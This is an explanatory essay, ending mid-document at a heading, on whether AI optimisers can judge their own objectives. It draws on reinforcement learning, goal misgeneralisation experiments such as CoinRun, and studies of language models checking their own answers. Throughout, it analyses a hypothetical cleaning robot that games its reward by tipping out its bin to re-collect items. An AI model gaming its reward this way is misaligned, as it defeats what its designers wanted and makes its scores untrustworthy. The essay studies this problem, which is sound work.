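# Can an Optimising System Have Its Own Standpoint on the Objective It Is Given?

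## What would it mean for an optimiser to have a standpoint on its objective?

A warehouse manager tells a packer to fill 60 boxes an hour. The packer has become good at meeting this quota. She knows which orders go quickly and leaves the awkward ones for the next shift. She also thinks the quota is a bad one, because it counts boxes but not breakages, and customers have started sending things back. She can think this and still meet the quota every hour. But her opinion might also lead her to pack a fragile order slowly, or one day to argue with the manager.

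Engineers often build artificial intelligence (AI) systems by writing down a score and then constructing, or training, a system that gets a high one. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a system could ever relate to its score as the packer relates to her quota. The system would have an internal standpoint on its objective if it had some basis for judging the score itself, if that basis belonged to the system and not only to its makers, and if the basis could change what the system does. Skill at getting a high score would not be enough.

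### Optimisers, objectives and a cleaning robot

Optimisation is the search for whatever does best by some measure, called the objective. The essay *The ground of optimization* describes a program that finds the square root of two. Its objective is the function (x² − 2)², which falls to zero when x² equals 2. The program starts from a guess of 1, where the slope of the function is −4, takes a small step downhill to 1.004, and repeats this until the slope is almost zero. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program will still reach 1.414. It checks every guess against the function but never checks the function itself, so if a programmer had typed a 3 in place of the 2, it would have found the square root of three just as efficiently.

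An optimiser is a system whose behaviour has been selected because it scores well on an objective. The selection can happen inside the system, as when a chess program compares possible moves, or beforehand, as when a training process repeatedly adjusts the system until it scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the word more narrowly, for a system that itself searches through possibilities using an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser in this narrower sense because its designer did the searching. The wider sense is more useful here because it includes trained systems whether or not they search internally. The bottle cap is still a useful example of something that does well by a standard without applying one.

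For example, the designers of a cleaning robot might want a clean room and give the robot +1 for each item of rubbish it collects. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and error, such a number is called a reward. The system receives a reward after each step, and the training process uses these rewards to adjust the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A simple policy for the robot would be to pick up any rubbish within reach and otherwise move on. The robot's objective over a run of T steps is the sum of its rewards, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T.

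The designers' objective has a flaw, because the robot could also score by tipping out its bin and collecting the same items again. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, describes the same problem in a vacuum cleaner that earns credit for the amount of dirt it cleans up, and can therefore maximise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Suppose the room holds ten items, and that collecting an item and tipping out the bin each take one step. Over 100 steps, a robot that collects everything and then stops earns 10 points, while one that tips out its bin whenever the floor is clear earns 91 and ends with nine items on the floor.

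An objective can also be written as a utility function, which gives a number to each way things could turn out. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, a magazine piece, describes utility as how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". When the outcome is uncertain, the usual method is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If each collected item is worth 1, a room with an even chance of holding six items or none has an expected utility of 3, which beats a room that certainly holds two. But the designers could choose a different utility function, one that takes off a point for every item still on the floor at the end. By that function the tidy policy scores 0 and the tipping policy −9, so the ranking reverses. *Intelligent Agents* recommends a similar repair, which gives credit for having a clean floor instead of for cleaning. In that example,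 the designer looks at the mess, sees what is wrong with the old objective and replaces it, and the machine only receives the replacement.

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If the robot's final goal is to collect as many items as possible, then keeping its battery charged and emptying its bin onto the floor are instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, and calls this the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. On his account, a more intelligent cleaning robot need not come to see the point of a clean room,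 and might just find a faster way to empty its bin onto the floor.

### Three questions about the robot

When people ask whether a machine can judge its objective for itself, they may have any of these in mind:

- Can the robot evaluate its behaviour by a standard?
- Is the standard its own?
- Can it evaluate the standard?

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish evaluating one's behaviour from having criteria of one's own. They hold that reinforcement learning systems evaluate their behaviour, but by criteria that come from outside. The robot example shows why evaluating the standard itself should also be distinguished from both.

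Whether the robot evaluates its behaviour at all depends on how its designers built it. After training, with the reward counter switched off, the robot may simply follow a policy of picking up whatever lies in front of it. The engineers can score its performance, but nothing in the robot does so, which makes it more like the bottle cap than its activity suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that training a system with reward does not establish that the system explicitly maximises that reward in use. Alternatively, the robot may predict how many points each plan would bring and carry out the plan with the highest total. In that case it does evaluate its behaviour by a standard, and it ranks the tipping plan above the tidy plan, by 91 points to 10.

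The standard need not be the planning robot's own, since the designers chose +1 per item and could have chosen something else. *The ground of optimization* calls this retargetability: by changing a few memory registers, an engineer can make a robot whose goal is to move a vase to one spot move it to another spot instead, and the robot works as well as before. The cleaning robot's planner would work equally well if the reward were for scattering rubbish. A manager can also change the packer's quota, and the packer will work to the new one, but her view about breakages will stay the same.

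But an outside origin does not by itself show that a standard is not the system's own. The packer's dislike of breakages may have come from a parent or an earlier employer, yet few people would say that it is not hers. If origin does not settle whether a standard belongs to a system, something else must, and accounts of what that is differ widely.

Suppose a robot must constantly repair itself and find fuel or else fall apart, and it sorts everything it meets according to whether that thing helps it keep going. Some philosophers would regard that standard as the robot's own, and they may be right. But the robot still has no way to ask whether keeping going is worth the trouble. Like the planning robot, which applies its designers' standard, it judges everything else by its standard without judging the standard itself.

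Evaluating an objective is not enough to show that a system has its own standpoint on it. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot add a second program that rejects any rule that could reward the same item twice. The robot now catches the flaw in +1 per item and stops tipping out its bin. This resembles the case of the packer and her quota, since the robot has evaluated its objective and changed its behaviour as a result. But the designers also wrote the test for double rewards, and the robot does not evaluate that test, so it has only judged one borrowed standard by another. The example therefore leaves open whether a standard that designers put in can become the machine's own, and we would have to assume that it can't to conclude that machines can never have a standpoint.

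An evaluation also has to be able to affect what the system does. Engineers could easily build a robot that prints "this is a bad objective" each morning and then tips out its bin as usual. If nothing the robot prints could ever affect its choice of plan, an observer can learn very little from the printing. The packer may also stick to her quota for years without protest, but her opinion of it could lead her to act differently in the right circumstances, so outward compliance is no evidence against a standpoint.

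### Consciousness and human benefit

The packer presumably feels something about her quota, such as irritation, but none of the three questions is about whether the robot feels anything. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, explicitly sets machine consciousness aside and looks only at how a system controls its own processing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise separates the topics, saying that an optimisation procedure can rank actions without having motives like a person's, and that this doesn't settle whether a given system is conscious. Somebody might still hold that a standpoint requires consciousness because nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing, but that is a substantial claim and needs its own argument.

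Whether the objective is good for people is also a separate question. Replacing +1 per item with credit for a clean floor makes the robot far more useful to its owner but does not change whose standard it is. A system might also have standards of its own that serve nobody else. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that every adaptive system must evaluate what it meets as favourable or unfavourable to its own persistence. Human welfare enters that evaluation only where it affects the system's survival. Whether machines may pursue their own objectives is likewise separate from whether they can have them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, which leaves open whether machines could have any.

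### The main answers

Four answers dominate the discussion. Sarma argues that an optimiser cannot have a standpoint on its objective, because a system whose every step maximises a single score has nothing outside that score that could hold it to a norm, meaning a standard it can meet or violate. A second view, which Rafiee and Sutton trace to Hans Jonas and Ezequiel Di Paolo, is that only living things can have one, because standards of one's own arise from the need to keep oneself in existence. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, leans towards yes for systems with the right structure, since a system able to reflect on its goals and how it acquired them might thereby change them, but Ward knew of no work that had tested AI systems for this ability. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has goals of its own depends on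 how an observer chooses to describe it.

These answers do not all conflict. The argument from self-maintenance is mainly about whose standard it is, and Ward's is mainly about evaluating that standard, so a person could accept both. The appeal to the observer is harder to reconcile with them because it casts doubt on the questions themselves. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and that a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling down a hill. An observer who dismisses such goals as meaningless needs a further principle, such as that talk of goals must be useful, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. *Agents and Devices* (2018) also starts from the idea that every physical system can be described either as an agent pursuing goals or as a device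 responding mechanically to its inputs. It then assigns each description a probability that depends partly on the observer's background knowledge.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that behaviour can leave it unclear exactly what a system's goal is. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, until the cleaning robot first tips out its bin, everything it does fits both the goal of cleaning the room and the goal of collecting as many items as possible. Tipping out the bin is strong evidence against the goal of cleaning the room, but it does not show whether the robot's goal is to collect items or to raise the number on the counter. Inspecting the robot's program might help. If an engineer finds that it compares plans by their predicted effect on the counter, the engineer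 has a better reason than convenience for calling the counter the robot's standard. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that even this way of attributing a goal would be objective, because reading a goal off a system's internal states requires assumptions about what those states mean.

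## What can a system judge when its objective is fixed?

Suppose the cleaning robot compares plans by the points they will bring. Its objective is +1 per item collected, and nothing the robot does can change that. It can still be wrong about, for example, where the rubbish is, which route is quickest or whether a trip to the charger is worth the time, and it can learn from its mistakes. Much of what people call good judgement is of this kind, and a system could have a great deal of it without ever judging its objective.

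### Values and prediction errors

Rewards often arrive late, so the robot needs some way to compare one item now with several items later. Reinforcement learning systems usually do this by discounting, which means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state (the situation the system is in) is the discounted total of the rewards it can expect from there on:

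V(s) = expected total of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A value function gives this number for every state, assuming that the system goes on following a particular policy.

Let γ be 0.9, and suppose one item lies one step away. The robot spends its first step moving, which earns nothing, and collects the item on its second, so the item is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The robot also expects to find a heap of three items behind the sofa, four steps away, and it can pick up all three at once. That heap is worth 0.9⁴ × 3, or about 1.97. If the robot has time for only one trip, it should go to the sofa.

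It goes, and there is only one item there. To learn from this, the robot uses the prediction error, which compares what it expected with what it got:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the system was in, R is the reward it then received and s′ is the state it reached. Beside the sofa there is no more delay to discount, so the robot's estimate is 3. It collects one item and expects nothing further, so the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −2. The learning rule moves the old estimate by some fraction of the error. If the fraction is a half, the estimate falls from 3 to 2. On the next trip, this lower estimate reduces the estimate for the position one step before the sofa from 2.7 to 2.25, and over many trips the correction reaches the start. If there is only ever one item behind the sofa, the trip's estimated value settles at about 0.66, and the nearby item becomes the better choice. A robot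 that plans with a map can correct its estimate faster, by changing one entry on the map and recalculating the total.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates the method with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. Twenty-five minutes later she is stuck in traffic and thinks she has another 25 to go. She can already move her original estimate towards 50, without waiting until she arrives. But she cannot learn from these estimates whether she should be going home, however carefully she revises them.

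This is because V(s) and V(s′) in the formula are estimates that the error is used to correct, while R is just the number received. The calculation would be the same even if the designers should never have given a point for that item.

### Relevance to an objective

A robot can also use a value function to work out what to ignore. The value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), is the discounted reward that the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. A feature of the situation is irrelevant to the objective if changing it doesn't change the value of any action. Swapping a red carpet for a blue one doesn't change the reward the robot can expect from turning left, turning right or waiting, so carpet colour is irrelevant. The bin's position is relevant because moving it two steps further away delays any rewards that depend on reaching it by two steps, which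 reduces their value by 19% at a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines irrelevant features, which a system can safely ignore, in much this way for each part of a larger task. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019), a robotics paper, cites a theorem that a system can merge two states if every action has the same best achievable value in both, and still learn an optimal policy under standard conditions. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when a system merges states whose action values are only close, the possible loss grows with the differences between those values.

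The definition's assumption that the robot acts well afterwards is important. Suppose training has left the robot with a pointless habit of turning back whenever it meets a red carpet. Given the habit, the carpet's colour helps predict how much the robot will collect, and so it affects the value of moving towards the carpet, though the colour still has no bearing on the best policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) uses a counterexample of this form to correct an older result in the field.

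Relevance in this sense depends entirely on the objective. If the designers took off a point for every tyre mark on a pale carpet, the carpet's colour would start to matter, and the robot could learn that it did. The definition also assumes that somebody has supplied a list of features to check. It is much harder to explain how a system might pick out what matters without such a list.

### Who evaluates, and by whose criteria

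The robot's value function is its own in one respect, because the robot built the estimates from its own experience. This is roughly why Rafiee and Sutton rank reinforcement learning above other kinds of AI on whether a system evaluates its own behaviour.

They start with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "rubbish" or "not rubbish". The training process compares each output with the label and adjusts the system. Without the labels, on their account, the system has no way to tell whether it got a photograph right. A classical planning program checks whether its goal conditions hold, but the answer is usually just yes or no, so the program has no running measure of how well things are going. Control systems do have one. A heating controller continuously measures how far the room is from 20 degrees and responds to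 the gap, but only to the current gap. Reinforcement learning adds consequences over time, so the walk to the sofa can count as good behaviour even though the first four steps earn no reward.

In each of these cases, people outside the system set the criteria, whether these are labels, goal conditions, a target temperature or a reward function.

Researchers have tried to make systems less dependent on outside criteria. One approach, intrinsic motivation, generates rewards inside the system, often for learning progress. For example, a robot that was never told to study balls might get a point for each centimetre by which it improves its forecasts of where a ball will roll. If its typical miss falls from 10 centimetres to 6, it gets 4 points. Once it can forecast the ball perfectly, the ball brings no more points and the robot has reason to move on to something else. Goal discovery goes a little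 further by letting the system construct objectives from its experience. A robot that set out for the window and ended up at the door can store the attempt as a successful trip to the door, and so acquire a goal it was never given. Rafiee and Sutton also mention active inference, a framework in which a system acts to keep its expected surprise low.

They regard all of this as progress, but say that full autonomy "remains unrealized". They use "full autonomy" to mean having standards that arise from the way the system is organised, as an organism's arise from its need to keep itself going. Tying rewards to a robot's bodily needs is a possible next step, but it doesn't settle what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. It could mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or perhaps the skills it has learned.

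A person could reject the biological standard and still see a difficulty with intrinsic motivation. The designers of the ball-watching robot did not choose its interest in balls, but they did write the rule that rewards learning progress, so the robot still has a fixed objective at a higher level. It applies that rule to balls, doors and everything else it meets, but it cannot judge whether learning progress is worth having, just as the cleaning robot cannot judge whether +1 per item is worth having.

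### Can language models mark their own answers?

Rafiee and Sutton extend their conclusion about supervised learning to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. They hold that such models cannot evaluate their own outputs without outside signals. Researchers have now tested this fairly directly, and it is too strong as a general claim.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. It answered 75.5% correctly. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked if it was correct, without hinting whether it was. The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. When allowed to answer again, its score rose to 79.2%. The model had given its top-ranked answer every time, so the gain could not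 have come from sampling a different answer by chance.

The experimenters also used the model's internal activity just after it finished an answer to predict which of its mistakes it would go on to catch. These predictions scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best prediction from its outward behaviour scored 0.72. The activity was present before the model reached the instruction to check its work. When the experimenters corrupted the information about the answer and then restored this activity, the model recovered its ability to detect errors, which suggests that the activity helps it do so.

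Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found something that looks even more like a value function. They defined the value of a partial solution to a maths problem as the chance that the model would reach the right answer, and found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict it. Other small groups of units tracked prediction errors, and their activity dipped when the reasoning went wrong. In a model trained with reinforcement learning, switching off the top 1% of value units in a single layer cut maths accuracy from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random units barely changed it. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because these units may simply have unusually large activity, in which case losing them would do damage whatever they encode. Researchers can also often read information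 out of a network that the network itself does not use. *Circe* (2026), for instance, scores a model's answers from its internal activity, but it does so with a formula that engineers wrote.

Other results favour Rafiee and Sutton. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four small open models to state their confidence after every step of a maths solution. At the step where a solution first went wrong, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%, and it rarely dropped noticeably. When Theron changed the stated confidence at that step to 10%, the models fixed more of their errors than when it was 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The same change at a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning. So these models could respond to doubt, but someone else had to supply it.

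Both experiments included a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Kumaran and colleagues found that it could detect errors, and Theron found that it could not, so model size can't be the whole explanation. In Kumaran's experiment the model was reviewing a complete factual answer, while in Theron's it was attaching percentages to a derivation it was still writing, which may well be harder.

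Another objection is that the models are not really evaluating themselves. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were right better than Llama did, which is odd if models have special access to their own reliability. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that such tests often measure knowledge of the subject rather than self-knowledge. That seems right, but it does not rescue the claim about outside signals. An accountant who rechecks her own sums is evaluating her work, even if a colleague would have done it better. The objection does show that a model can mark its own answers without special insight into itself. The standard it uses is correctness, which was set by the question.

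### Goals and reasons

A system that evaluates its behaviour by a standard may also literally have a goal. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals, and therefore minimal agents, while supervised learning does not.

Butlin begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is an action if the system learned to produce it in response to some inner state, and learned this partly because that state tracks something in the world. A bird's learned pecking at red pellets qualifies. Butlin objects that the outputs of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, also qualify. AlexNet learned to output "panda" when an inner pattern associated with pandas appears, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

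Butlin argues that agency requires sensitivity to what a system's outputs lead to. He contrasts AlexNet, which labels pictures, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. A joystick move may earn no points itself but be the only way to reach the part of the game where points are available. DQN's prediction errors pass credit for those points back to the move, so DQN learns to make the move because of what follows. AlexNet's labels have no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would not adjust for such an effect if there were one. Butlin therefore defines an agent as a system that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and that works to bring about a particular kind of feedback over time.

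This definition excludes some systems that one might expect it to include. A program that plans with a model supplied entirely by its programmer is not an agent, since it has learned nothing. Nor is a language model that has only learned to predict text, although Butlin notes that developers sometimes fine-tune such models with reinforcement learning. The hardest case is a copy that engineers could make by recording everything a trained reinforcement learner does and using supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to consequences.

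A natural objection is that two systems with exactly the same dispositions can't differ in whether they have goals. Butlin replies that each system's history explains why it acts as it does, and that these explanations differ. This is persuasive about where the behaviour came from, but less helpful for deciding whether a system has a standpoint that could change what it does, since the copy and the original will behave identically from now on. Butlin also counts a reinforcement learner as an agent after its learning has stopped, so the cleaning robot would still be an agent with a goal if its reward counter were switched off and it blindly picked up whatever lay in front of it, even though nothing in it was evaluating anything.

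Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. For example, the robot with the map heads for the sofa because the map shows three items there, and it turns round if the entry changes to one. A robot that has only stored values will keep going to the sofa until enough poor trips have lowered the sofa's stored value. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that robots of this second sort can also have fast, habitual intentions, so searching ahead may not be the only route to purposeful action.

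A robot with a fixed objective can have reasons for its actions, but not for the objective itself. Items behind the sofa are a reason to go there, and a low battery is a reason to recharge first. The robot may even have to learn where the rewards are. R-Max, one of the algorithms Butlin discusses, keeps a table of the reward it expects in each state and looks several steps ahead to find the sequence with the highest total. It can discover that an entry in the table is wrong, but only by comparing it with the rewards it actually receives.

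Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid drawing a single line between agents and everything else. They describe seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
- having or acquiring goals, and directing its resources at them
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
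- planning sequences of actions and monitoring them
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, checks the dust level and switches itself on has several of these features to a modest extent, and Chai and Railton call it a low-level agent. The cleaning robot scores rather higher on them.

Chai and Railton also point out that people currently set most of the goals that AI systems pursue, but that the idea of agency doesn't require this. Humans and other animals revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans. Chai and Railton connect this with flexibility: fixed responses take few resources and work well in familiar conditions, but they leave an agent poorly equipped when conditions change. If they are right, neither being a machine nor being an agent means that the robot's objective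 must come from outside.

A system can acquire new goals without evaluating its old ones. A robot could pick a new objective at random every week, for example, without ever finding fault with any of them. Chai and Railton treat self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms as further capacities of more sophisticated agents, separate from the seven basic ones. A system could therefore have all seven to a high degree and still accept its objective without evaluating it.

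### Tipping out the bin

The cleaning robot's flaw shows how little the extra skill helps. Suppose the floor is clear, the bin holds ten items and the robot has always stopped at this point, so it values the situation at 0. Then it accidentally knocks the bin over. If each item takes one step to collect, a floor with ten items on it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.51. The prediction error is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 6.51 − 0, or roughly +5.86. The learning process responds to this large positive error just as it would if the robot had found a heap of rubbish that nobody knew about. If the robot goes on tipping and collecting indefinitely, the value of a clear floor with a full bin rises to about 8.54, against 0 for leaving the room clean.

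Every ability described so far makes the robot better at tipping out its bin and picking the same items up again. A value function lets it take into account the reward that comes after tipping, even though tipping itself earns nothing. A map lets it choose the spot where the items will be easiest to pick up again. Intrinsic motivation might lead it to discover the trick sooner. None of these abilities gives it a basis for objecting to the trick. If an item rolls under the sofa and the robot can't reach it, the run will go worse than predicted, and the robot will learn to tip the bin more carefully.

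## Is the objective a system was given the objective it has?

The robot that tips out its bin is at least pursuing the points its designers award, but training does not guarantee even that. If every piece of rubbish in the training rooms were a white wrapper, a robot could earn full points by learning to collect white things. In a new house, it might then drive past a banana skin and pick up a white sock.

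"The objective the robot was given" is therefore ambiguous. The designers wanted a clean room. Their training objective, the score the training process used to change the robot, was +1 per item of rubbish. The robot's learned goal, which is what it steers towards after training, is white things. Systems that follow instructions, such as language models, receive another objective with each request. Anyone who asks whether the robot can judge its objective needs to say which one they mean, since a robot that steers towards white things may contain nothing that corresponds to a point per item of rubbish.

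### What reward does to a policy

Many systems learn by a method known as policy gradients. The policy contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ, and π_θ(a|s) stands for the probability that it chooses action a in state s. After an attempt, the simplest version of the method changes the parameters like this:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

Here α sets the size of the step and G is the total reward that followed the action. The last term is the direction of parameter change that most quickly makes that action more likely.

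Suppose the robot has a single parameter, θ, and a single choice, whether to pick up a wrapper or drive on, and that it picks the wrapper up with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 this probability is 50%, and the last term is 0.5 for picking up. Let α be 0.5 as well. If the robot picks up the wrapper and earns 1 point, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of picking up the next wrapper rises to about 56%. Earning 2 points would have doubled the change in θ and raised the probability to 62%. Earning none would have left it at 50%, and losing a point would have cut it to 44%.

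Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier on the change to θ. The robot chooses actions using π_θ(a|s), which depends on the camera image and the parameters and has no term for reward. Training might still build some representation of reward into the parameters, but the update doesn't require it.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that, for this reason, a trained system does not in general optimise reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When the cleaning robot gets a point, those computations probably concern wrappers, doorways and its own gripper. The robot would come to seek reward only if computations about reward were already guiding its behaviour, because otherwise there would be no such computations to strengthen.

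Training selects systems that earn high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that went along with reward. In rooms where all the rubbish is white, a robot that collects white things scores as well as one that seeks points. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

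Turner had in mind methods that adjust a policy directly. A robot that searches through plans for the highest predicted reward does have reward as its target, because its designers built the search that way. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Distinguishing the algorithm from the policy it produces resolves some of this disagreement. The policy-gradient update pushes expected reward upwards, but the resulting policy may steer towards something else. Turner has since accepted that language models weaken one of his arguments. They learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the computations that training would have to strengthen may already be there.

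The earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) suggested that training could produce a system that itself searches through plans using an inner objective. Training responds only to how well the behaviour scores, so it could leave in place any inner objective that led to high-scoring behaviour. The robot that collects white things would be an example if it compared plans by how many white things each would bring in. But as Langosco and colleagues point out, a system can pursue the wrong goal without searching through plans. A policy that turned towards white patches would also pick up the sock.

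### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues produced the standard example with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the character still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

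In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. The way training combines scores across levels also matters. If a coin worth 10 points is somewhere unusual in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it there loses only a hundredth of a point on average. Its worst-case regret, the largest amount by which it falls short of the best possible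 score in any level, is still 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that agents can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it minimises worst-case regret. In experiments, practical methods for minimising this regret helped but did not always find a policy that achieved the minimum.

In another game, agents collected keys and earned points for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. The agents behaved as though collecting keys, at first a means to opening chests, were worth doing in itself.

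A system may not even have learned a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two learned parts, a policy and a value function. The value function gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The experimenters then built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases it went through and kept moving right, even as the value estimates fell. The policy had apparently learned to move right and the value function to favour being at the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

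In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether it is possible to predict what a system will learn to pursue. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one target object and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first over 100 runs. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been rewarded for reaching. Even though training had never required a choice between two targets, one score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

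The agents also carried goals over from earlier training. One that learned to reach a blue diamond, and later a red cross, still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value the shared feature more and the new feature less.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training adjusts the feature values until the current target's value reaches a fixed level, say 1. If every feature is equally easy to learn, training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" 0.5 each. Suppose the next target is a red cross. "Red" already supplies 0.5, so training splits the missing 0.5 between "red" and "cross", which finish at 0.75 and 0.25. Training on the red cross alone would have given "cross" 0.5. "Diamond" keeps its 0.5 because nothing in the second stage lowers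 it.

The full model, which also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, correctly predicted which object an agent favoured 87.71% of the time when it used the agent's whole training history. A version that used only the latest training objective was correct 77.28% of the time. These were small networks in toy mazes, with one training run per recipe, so the details may not carry over to larger systems. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that the objective a system has is simply the last one its trainers used.

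### Goals that fit the same behaviour

In each of these experiments people worked out a goal from behaviour, which is risky because some goals fit whatever a system does.

The simplest reward function that makes any behaviour optimal is zero for everything, because no action then earns more than another. Abel and colleagues trace this result to Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng's work on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering a reward function from behaviour.

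Another case arises if every reward is multiplied by −1, so that the cleaning robot's tipping plan is worth −91 instead of 91 and its tidy plan −10 instead of 10. A robot that picks the lowest total will then tip out its bin, just as one that maximises the original total does. In general, a perfect maximiser of a reward function R and a perfect minimiser of −R make the same choices in every situation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that looking for the simplest explanation does not solve the general problem, because explanations that get a system's goals badly wrong can be about as simple as correct ones.

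How much this matters depends on how the rival descriptions differ. Langosco and colleagues borrow a useful distinction from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Some descriptions express the same goal in different ways. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so no experiment could detect the doubling and it doesn't matter which description we use. Other descriptions imply different behaviour in a situation the system has not yet met. An experimenter can then find out which is right by creating that situation, as the experimenters did when they moved the coin.

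Reversing the sign can be just a change of notation. An accountant who minimises losses works to the same standard as one who maximises profits. The claim is more serious if someone says that the robot really wants −R, so that it hates collecting rubbish and always picks the plan it considers worst. No behaviour could refute this, but there is little reason to believe it of a robot, because −R's only role in the explanation is to be reversed. The problem is harder with people, who do sometimes choose badly by their own standards, so an odd choice may show an odd goal or just a mistake.

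The zero reward has a different weakness. It fits any behaviour because it predicts none in particular. Suppose a character can go left to a coin or right to a wall, and it goes right in all ten levels. An observer who thought its goal was to move right might have given each of these choices a 95% chance, while one who thought it was indifferent would have given each 50%. After ten levels, the evidence favours the goal of moving right by 1.9¹⁰, or about 600 to 1. Langosco and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this calculation in a small grid world, based on the comparison between agents and devices. They found a 99.99% probability that a policy that reliably went to the wrong place was an agent with a goal, while the probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The figures depend on the observer's prior beliefs, but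 most reasonable observers would agree when the evidence is this lopsided.

### Changing beliefs and looking inside

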